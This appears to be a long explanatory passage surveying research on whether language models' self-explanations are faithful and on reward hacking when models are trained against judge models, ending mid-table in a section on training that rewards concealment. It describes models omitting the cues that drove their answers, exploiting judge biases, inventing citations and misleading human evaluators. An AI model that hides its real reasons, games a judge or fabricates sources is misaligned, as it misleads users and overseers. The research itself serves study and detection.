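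The first kind comes from other tests of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had failed the cue test and replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In a separate test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations they could test this way had a step that the model could not forget without changing its answer. Results varied greatly between models, and for Gemma-3-4B on one set of questions, none of 83 explanations had such a step.

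Mayne and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning helped produce the answer, from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether it accurately describes how the model got there. Tests that replace or unlearn the reasoning measure only the causal kind. A text can help produce an answer and still conceal why the model argued for that answer.

The second kind of evidence comes from repeated sampling. Zaman and Srivastava had each model answer the same question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would attribute the answer to the cue. With the professor cue, the estimate reached about 90% for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16. With the metadata and black-square cues, it hardly rose with *k* for the smaller models. They conclude that Gemma often reasons about the professor but doesn't always write it down.

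Chance alone could produce the same pattern. On one set of science questions, Gemma credited the professor in 246 of 1,427 attempts, or 17%. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, at least one of 16 attempts would credit the professor 95% of the time. Gemma credited the metadata tag in 10 of 2,282 attempts, or 0.4%, and at that rate at least one of 16 attempts would credit the tag only 7% of the time. So one curve can rise steeply while the other stays nearly flat just because the single-attempt rates differ. In any case, a user normally sees one explanation, and most single explanations left the cue out.

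The third kind is the most informative. Zaman and Srivastava removed the cue from the question but gave the models the reasoning they had written when it was present. If that reasoning did not affect the answer, including it should have made no difference. Reasoning written with the professor cue raised the probability of the suggested answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though it never mentioned the professor.

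In one of their examples, the question is whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without the cue, the model wrote that the mercury would resist the coin's movement, and it answered no. When the professor favoured "yes", it wrote that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and it answered yes. The new reasoning plausibly helped produce the new answer. But a reader would think the answer depended on the physics of mercury, and would wrongly expect the same answer without the professor.

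Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing cue doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful, and that seems right. A second rerun can distinguish an incomplete explanation from a false one by changing the factor the explanation names as well as the one it omits. The bank's letter fails this check because halving the applicant's debt doesn't change the decision.

### Comparing influential concepts with the ones an explanation names

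Cue tests plant an influence and look for it, whereas *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests the influences already present in a question. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

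The full method repeats this for every concept in a question. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts and writes edited versions of the question that each change or remove one of them. The explainer answers each version 50 times. The method then calculates two numbers for each concept:

- The *causal effect* is how far the explainer's answers shift when the concept changes. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
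- The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that name the concept as an influence. The helper model acts as a judge here and needs only the text.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. It is high if the explanations mostly name the concepts that matter. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, and one of them asks for help with measurements. The question is which of them is generally incompetent.

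| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: named in | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: named in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| The men's wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned the men's actions, which hardly affected its answer, and never mentioned their wealth, which affected it strongly. The plain correlation for these three rows is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also uses the other questions in the set to make the estimate more stable.

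The edits also showed what kind of influence was missing from the explanations. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, citing the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, though the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the model to avoid judging people when their social identity is mentioned.

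A single score can hide this kind of detail. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question even though 98% of its explanations left out the men's wealth, which had a substantial effect. The scores are also imprecise. Over 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the 90% intervals overlap so much (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o) that the order could easily be wrong.

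The method can also fail when concepts are correlated. If a patient's symptoms and test results both point to the same disease, removing either one may leave the diagnosis unchanged, and both will seem unimportant.

### Predicting the explainer's other answers

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this property simulatability, and they can test for it without deciding in advance which influences to look for. An observer, usually another language model, sees a question, the explainer's answer and a related question. It predicts the explainer's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The explainer then answers the related question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

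*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defines the benefit as

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanations)

Suppose an observer predicts the bank model's decisions on 100 altered applications. It gets 60 right after seeing only the original decisions and 72 right after also reading the letters. The gain is 12 percentage points. The observer made 40 errors without the letters, so the normalised gain is 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%.

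This would show that the letters, taken together, give this observer usable information about how the model decides, but not that any particular letter is faithful. The gain would be the same whether the letters corrected 12 predictions and spoiled none or corrected 25 and spoiled 13. The result also depends on which applications the tester altered. If the tester changed no postcodes, the letters could score well even if they completely left out the postcode's influence.

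The study used 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. The cases were mostly real records, such as patients' or employees' details. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 to 10.8 points across five observer models, depending on the explainer. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. It was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

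Most of this gain didn't require an explanation from the model itself. The GPT-5 models had a normalised gain of 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other companies' models that had given the same answer. Across the five model families, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. The remainder is statistically significant and suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions, but a sensible guess about why anyone would give that answer was nearly as useful.

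The gain also depends on the observer. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. The explanations helped partly by correcting the observers when they wrongly predicted that a small change in the input would change the answer, which they did too often. A stronger observer makes fewer of these mistakes, so there are fewer to correct.

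Averages can hide serious failures. On a set of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30.4%, which means its explanations made predictions of its behaviour worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. Contrary to that explanation, it swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the genders.

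The study calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The figure may be too high as a measure of harm, because the observers might also have been wrong without the explanation. Hase and Potts use a stricter definition, which counts an explanation as harmful only if the observer was right without it and wrong with it.

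### Testing the claims in a single explanation

A tester can check a single explanation by running the model to test the explanation's claims. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. A language model drafts an explanation of why a game-playing program chose an action, splits the draft into claims, and tests the doubtful ones. If the draft attributes the choice to iron in the player's inventory, the system removes the iron and runs the program again. If the action stays the same, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

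The researchers scored each explanation by having a language model derive predictions from it, then running the program to see whether the predictions came true. Explanations that had already been checked by running the program scored 0.46. Those the language model had only reread and revised scored 0.18, about the same as those with no revision (0.17). Fluency was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three groups.

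The comparison somewhat favours the system that runs the program, because checking and scoring used the same kind of edit. The predictions the scorer tests also come from each explanation, so one with simpler claims may get an easier test. Even so, rereading added essentially nothing, as one would expect if the missing information was about the program's behaviour.

Kim and colleagues also show how prior knowledge can inflate this kind of score. On three familiar datasets, including one about diabetes, a language model with no access to the explained program scored 0.74, higher than their system's 0.70. It could guess what a sensible program would predict from a patient's details. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reduces this problem by subtracting the observer's accuracy without explanations.

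### The case that existing tests don't suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. Most of these tests change the input and see whether the output changes. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, they depend on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, and language models violate all of them:

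- *The same reasoning gives the same answer.* Answers can vary between runs.
- *Similar inputs lead to similar reasoning.* Small changes to a prompt can alter the answer, and so can a request for an explanation.
- *Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.* A model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, and an edited input may read so unnaturally that the model refuses to answer.

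Better experiments can deal with the first two points. A tester can run each version many times, as Matton and colleagues did, and add irrelevant edits as a control. If changing the postcode alters 30% of decisions and changing a comma alters 2%, sensitivity to trivial edits doesn't explain the difference.

The third point is harder to answer. If an explanation attributes the answer to a word, but the model gives the same answer after that word is removed, the explanation may be false, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. The model might also have recovered the same information from elsewhere in the input. Changing several related features together would help separate these possibilities. Using real records as the altered inputs avoids most of the unnatural text, but it works only where suitable records exist.

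The paper has no experiments of its own and sets simulatability aside in a footnote, so its criticism covers only some of the available tests. It recommends paying more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions, but faithfulness would still need testing, because the paper also accepts that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### What the tests cost

Running the explainer is usually the most expensive part of the test. To test one loan letter for ten possible influences, with 50 runs of the original application and 50 of each altered version, the bank would need 550 runs. Matton and colleagues limited each of their datasets to 30 questions because of cost. Kim and colleagues' system used about 38,700 tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) per question with claim checks, and 14,900 without them. A judge model's review is cheaper. Young paid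 $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to review all 10,276 cases, about half a cent each.

Random variation is the main reason for so many runs. Suppose the bank's model approves an application 60% of the time. Two runs on the same application will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, of the time, so one changed decision doesn't show that the postcode matters. Even with 50 runs of each version, a difference in approval rates of less than about 19 percentage points could easily be chance. Detecting an effect as small as the 3.7-point effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions takes thousands of runs.

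Randomness in the model's answers also limits how well an explanation can score. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, an observer that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%, because the model sometimes gave a different one. The model's measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The altered inputs also have to make sense. When the same study applied Matton and colleagues' editing method to breast cancer records, some of the edited records described medically inconsistent patients. A model's response to an impossible patient may reveal little about how it responds to real ones. Checking the edits takes experts' time.

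Finally, the tester needs access to the exact version of the model that made the decision. The bank has this access, but an applicant who has only the letter does not, and neither does a judge model that the applicant asks for help.

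## How training against a judge changes what explanations say

Developers use judges' scores to change what the explainer writes, either by keeping the highest-scoring of several drafts or by training the explainer to write drafts that score well. Both methods make any feature that raises the score more common, whether or not it improves the explanation.

### A model of selection

Let *v* be the quality a judge can see in a draft, such as how clear and thorough it seems, and let *h* be a quality the judge can't see, such as whether the private figures are right. Suppose both follow a standard normal distribution across the explainer's drafts, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

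h = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·e

where *e* is random variation that has nothing to do with *v*. A judge that scores only *v* doesn't change the average of *e* by picking the best draft, so *h* changes by ρ times the change in *v*. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, which gives the following results for best-of-16 selection.

| Correlation (ρ) | Change in visible quality | Change in hidden quality |
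|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.77 | +0.88 |
| 0 | +1.77 | 0 |
| −0.3 | +1.77 | −0.53 |

If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with hidden quality, the average winner has about the hidden quality of a draft at the 81st percentile, compared with the 30th percentile if the correlation is −0.3. The judge's scores rise equally whatever the correlation, so readers can't tell from them whether hidden quality rose or fell. Choosing the winner from more drafts makes any rise or fall larger. With 100 drafts and a correlation of −0.3, hidden quality falls by 0.75 standard deviations.

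How thorough an explanation looks is quite possibly negatively correlated with its accuracy. Adding three figures to a refusal letter makes it look more thorough, but also makes it more likely to contain an error.

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the explainer, so ρ stays the same. Training can change ρ, because a sign of quality such as a named source no longer distinguishes good letters from bad ones once the explainer learns to include it in every letter.

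Suppose training consists of three rounds of best-of-16 selection. After each round, the explainer's drafts resemble the previous winners but vary as much as before. If ρ, the correlation between visible and hidden quality, is 0.5 in the first round, 0 in the second and −0.3 in the third, visible quality rises by 1.77 standard deviations every round, while hidden quality rises by 0.88, stays level, then falls by 0.53. Real training is more gradual, but several of the experiments below found the same pattern.

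### Separating quality from bias

Raising a score without improving what it stands for is called reward hacking. It is hard to study because nobody can observe the true quality of an open-ended answer directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

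Hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term while true quality stays level or falls. An ordinary judge's score mixes bias with quality, so Wang and colleagues added a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The features were certain words, good wishes to the reader, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format. The researchers recorded the normal score and the added bias separately, so they could see which was rising.

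The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of the four biases on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. In the other two, they suspect the model produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

Features that accompanied good answers early in training were generally exploited sooner. Good wishes in health answers were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model began exploiting it only at steps 460 and 478. A positive correlation at the start of training does not prevent exploitation, because ordinary training makes the feature more common along with good answers, and the bonus then keeps rewarding it. This pattern is tentative because there were only six runs.

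The self-praise bonus did the most damage. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The other two hacked health models scored slightly higher than before training, so hacking can also show up as a smaller improvement than training without the bias would have produced.

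Testing with a different judge doesn't always reveal the problem. The model that learned self-praise on the instruction-following tasks scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark marked by a judge model, up from 10.3 before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also rewarded some of the same patterns.

They also built an agent that looks for hacking by comparing answers from early and late in training. The agent had access to the answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bias scores. It detected hacking in all six runs and dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that read one answer's reasoning at a time missed three of the six, which makes sense because a single answer that wishes the reader well isn't suspicious. Comparing answers over training is useful for finding a bias that produces a visible habit, but would be less useful for false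 claims that vary from one answer to the next. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Errors by the training judge

Planted biases show how hacking develops, but not how much of it an ordinary judge causes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges with only their natural faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a judge decided whether the answer met each criterion. The reward was

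reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

which always lies between 0 and 1. In the full formula, undesirable criteria have negative weights, and only the size of the weight counts.

Suppose the bank scores its refusal letters with this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives a ground for refusal | 4 |
| Names a source for the limit | 3 |
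| Explains how to appeal | 2 |
| Contains a false claim | −1 |

The letter that cites the invented Harwick Report gives a ground and names a source but doesn't mention appeals. If the judge treats the report as real, the letter scores (4 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. Without a source, it would score (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.5, so inventing the report raises the reward by 0.3.

A judge that detects that the report is fake will deduct the last point, but the letter still scores 0.7. A better judge reduces the reward for inventing the report but doesn't eliminate it, because the rubric gives more weight to naming a source than to avoiding falsehoods. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions.

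To study the judge's errors, they trained two models in medicine and two in science, in each case one with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. For every question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm made those that scored above average more likely. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

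Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures, including the 65% for the weak judge, cover only newly credited criteria, not everything the judge credited. They could also rise without the model getting better at exploiting the judge, because once real improvements become rare, a larger share of new credits will come from the judge's random mistakes. But the total rewards also diverged under the weak judge, where the training reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same increase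 in wrongly credited criteria.

Training with the weak judge still produced a net improvement by some measures. The medical model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The wrongly credited criteria, 53,447 in all, fell into three groups of similar size:

- *Part of a requirement counted as the whole (36.0%).* The criterion asks for the limit and the appeal procedure, and the letter gives only the limit.
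- *Something unstated counted as stated (34.6%).* The criterion asks the letter to say that the decision is final. The letter never does, but the judge infers it from the tone.
- *A related statement counted as the required one (29.4%).* The criterion asks how the bank calculated the 48%, and the letter merely discusses debt.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in much the same proportions. They resemble the earlier errors with mathematical proofs, where a judge supplied a missing step and then accepted the proof. If a judge does this occasionally, the marking error is small, but a model trained against that judge learns that it can leave the step out.

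Using a stronger judge helps, but a model can still learn to exploit a judge more capable than itself. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training against judges that reasoned before scoring produced better models than training against judges that didn't, according to a stronger evaluator. But with enough training, Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

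Stopping earlier is another remedy, but the training judge's scores can't show when to stop because they keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in its instructions, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. When this probability stops rising relative to the probability with the rubric, the model has stopped learning to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, this happened within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The signal could spare a developer from running a panel, but it only measures how well the model has learned the rubric, including any mistakes in it.

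### What a rubric leaves out

The stronger judge applied the medical rubrics well, and the model trained against it improved according to those rubrics. It is less clear whether the answers themselves improved. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of three judges compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

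The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics probably explains this. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, a warning or a clear style, had 90.2% of the weight, while those that required the answer to avoid something, such as errors or fabrications, had 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong.

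During training, the share of presence criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change added about 13.4 points to the rubric score and the second subtracted about 0.2. Even if the trained model had broken every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, and its score would still have risen substantially.

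Some of the presence criteria were also easy to satisfy. The share of safety disclaimer criteria that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a sentence telling the reader to see a doctor will satisfy many of them. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is correlational. When the model satisfied more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria satisfied (−0.01), so the longer answers seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

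Answer length matters for interpreting the fall in factual correctness. In the comparison without a rubric, the judges had to give a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four. An answer three times as long, with the same proportion of errors, would therefore get a lower mark. The judges also had to score a long answer with several errors below a short one with none. This may well be the right standard for medical advice, but it differs from the criteria used in training and penalises the length that training had encouraged.

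HealthBench gives absence criteria more weight (22.5%). When the same trained model answered HealthBench questions, Mahmoud and colleagues found that its overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. This smaller decline doesn't show that balanced rubrics help, because the model had trained on the same unbalanced rubrics in both cases and the judges gave these ratings without any rubric. It must come from something else about the questions or the answers. Testing the effect of balance would require training two models with the same criteria and different weights, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for later.

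All these results rely on scores from a panel of judge models. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and scientific experts, the panel members had F1 scores of 79 to 81, averaged over passes and failures. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. The panel was therefore no closer to the experts than the strong training judge, at least on those answers, and all of these models may share some errors. Each configuration also had only one training run.

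Changing the weights wouldn't help if the rubric never mentions the fault. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to find such gaps before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer passes. In one example, an answer to a question about the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, while the revised one also catches the error about Asia.

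Using the revised rubrics, a judge picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of comparisons, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. Models trained with the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method works for omissions that a judge can recognise once it sees them. It wouldn't produce a criterion that catches the bank's unfaithful letter, because the model checking for defects couldn't detect that the postcode had decided the case.

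### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric scores the model on the same criteria at every training step. Many criteria, such as being well organised, recur across prompts, so a shortcut that satisfies one of them raises the score on every prompt that includes it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether randomly leaving out criteria would make such shortcuts less rewarding.

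They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each model's answers to questions from other datasets. They didn't use Sonnet for training because it cost about 20 times as much.

Without dropout, the two judges' scores rose together at first. In medicine, Sonnet's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Consistent harshness would explain lower scores throughout, but not a decline while the other judge's scores rose. Sonnet could still have been increasingly marking answers down for the model's new style, but style alone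 is a less likely explanation because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

With Rubric Dropout, each training step ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. All 16 answers to the same prompt get the same shortened rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. This might help because answers that depend on one trick get a less steady reward than answers that are better in several ways. For example, two answers might each lead the rest of their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 and the other because of four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always either 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't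 claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model.

| Criteria ignored | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average late in training | Science: peak | Science: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout improved the late scores by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The smaller models mostly improved as well, though the better dropout rate varied. For the smallest medical model, ignoring half the criteria did not change the late score.

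Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, Sonnet's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria ignored, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 67.5%, much better than the 57.4% that dropout averaged late in training. A developer who can occasionally check scores with a stronger judge would therefore gain more by stopping at the peak. Dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop, because it requires no extra judging.

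Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each copy has a separate 50% chance of being dropped, both will be dropped only 25% of the time. Treating the copies as one raises this to 50%. This version did better than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the model's answers differed most did worse than ordinary training, with a late medical score of 27.0% compared with 28.2%. Each condition had one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

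Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, and it doesn't help the judge check anything. In the science results, it had almost no effect on the citation criteria. At the end of training, Sonnet graded the two larger models as meeting fewer than 1% of these criteria, with or without dropout.

### Rewarding citations

Citations are an obvious target for reward hacking, because an invented source looks as good as a real one to a judge that doesn't check it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea on already-trained models, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance.

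The study used 900 questions about American federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked about well-known works, a third about obscure but real ones, and a third about works that don't exist. The models came from three families, each with four versions saved at successive stages of training:

1. The base model, which has only learned to predict text.
2. The model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers.
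3. The model after preference training, which makes it favour answers that raters preferred.
4. The final released model.

Every version answered each question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. Software and a judge with web search then checked the citations. An answer counted as a fabrication if at least one of its citations was fake.

On the questions about obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose with training from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final ones, partly because base models rarely cite anything. The OLMo-2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version, so its low fabrication rate doesn't show that it was more careful.

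The rise was not steepest for obscure works, contrary to Naboulsi's prediction. The odds ratio for the extra rise was 1.09 per stage (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), where 1 means no extra rise. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so Naboulsi added three more models, which raised the chance to 83%. The odds ratio was then 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly opposite to the prediction.

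This null result is stronger evidence against the specific prediction than against reward hacking in general. A judge that gives higher scores to any explanation with sources would reward fake ones on every kind of question, so fake sources could become more common across all of them.

The clearest effect came from changing the prompt.

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for at least two citations |
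|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models with further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 points in the trained models and lowered it by 8.3 in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised fabrication much less, so length wasn't the main cause. With the three added models, the difference was 41.5 points. The fall wasn't consistent across base models, since fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7% in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B.

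Naboulsi also built a deliberately naive judge, a simple statistical model that uses only surface features such as the number of citations and whether the authors and venues look plausible. It scored a trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. Such a judge would therefore reward adding citations, but there is little sign that it would reward more convincing fakes. Nobody has shown that the reward models used to train these families behaved like it.

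Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". The trained models may be better at following instructions, including an instruction to give sources they don't have. The timing also suggests that reward hacking isn't the main cause. Most of the rise occurred during supervised fine-tuning, after which the odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base model, compared with 17 times after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, so there is no reward to hack. The model could learn from those examples to cite sources without gaining the knowledge to do it accurately.

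The exact rates are uncertain. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi alone checked, the checking process found 78% of the fake citations, and 78% of those it called fake were fake. The judge also became more likely to call citations fake partway through the study, though there was no sign that this affected the training stages differently.

To settle the matter, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, one that counts all citations and one that counts only those a database can confirm. The second reward would also be a sensible precaution because invented titles would earn nothing, but a model could still earn it by citing real works that don't support its claims. Nearly all the bad citations in the study of Colombian law described earlier were of this kind, so the reward would also need a judge that reads the source and checks whether it supports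 the claim.

### Human evaluators

The idea that training can make wrong answers more convincing predates rubrics. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model that imitates human ratings.

In one study, researchers trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using two different reward models. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often.

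| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The original model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, which made it easier to reject.

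The evaluators had the passages, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. The evaluators probably had to rely on the argument for much of what they didn't read. More time might have helped, although Wen and colleagues didn't test this. Training with the correct answers as the reward made the models more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. But this training requires an answer key, which is usually missing when people turn to judges.

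There is now good reason to doubt these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they believe made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The human ratings may still show that the particular models Wen and colleagues produced easily mislead people, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such models.

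## How training against a judge can make explanations less faithful

A better-informed judge could have caught many of the faults in these experiments, such as invented sources and unmet criteria. Training can also reward an explainer for hiding why it gave its answer. A judge that sees only the text can't detect this, however much it knows about the world.

### Why concealment can earn the highest reward

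Suppose the bank forbids its model to use postcodes, even though they help predict which borrowers will repay. During training, a reward model scores the bank model's letters and its decisions on past loans. It gives 10 points for a correct decision and subtracts 4 if the letter lists the postcode as a factor. The bank's model decides correctly 60% of the time without the postcode and 90% of the time with it.

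| What the bank's model does | Average reward | Average reward if the reward model could detect the postcode's use |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the postcode | 6 | 6 |
| Uses it and admits this | 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 |
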